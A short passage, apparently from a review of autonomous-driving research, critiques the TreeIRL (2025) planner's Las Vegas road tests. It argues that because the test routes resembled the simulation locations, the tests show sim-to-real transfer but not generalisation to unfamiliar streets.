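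The same limitation applies to *TreeIRL* (2025), which tested a partly learned planner on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver. The planner combines a search through possible manoeuvres with a scoring method learned from human driving. The road tests included dense traffic on the Strip and downtown, but the routes covered locations similar to those in the simulations the team had already used to assess the planner. These tests can show whether good results in simulation hold up on real streets. To show whether the planner can handle unfamiliar streets, the team would need to repeat the manoeuvres in a part of the city kept out of both training and simulation.
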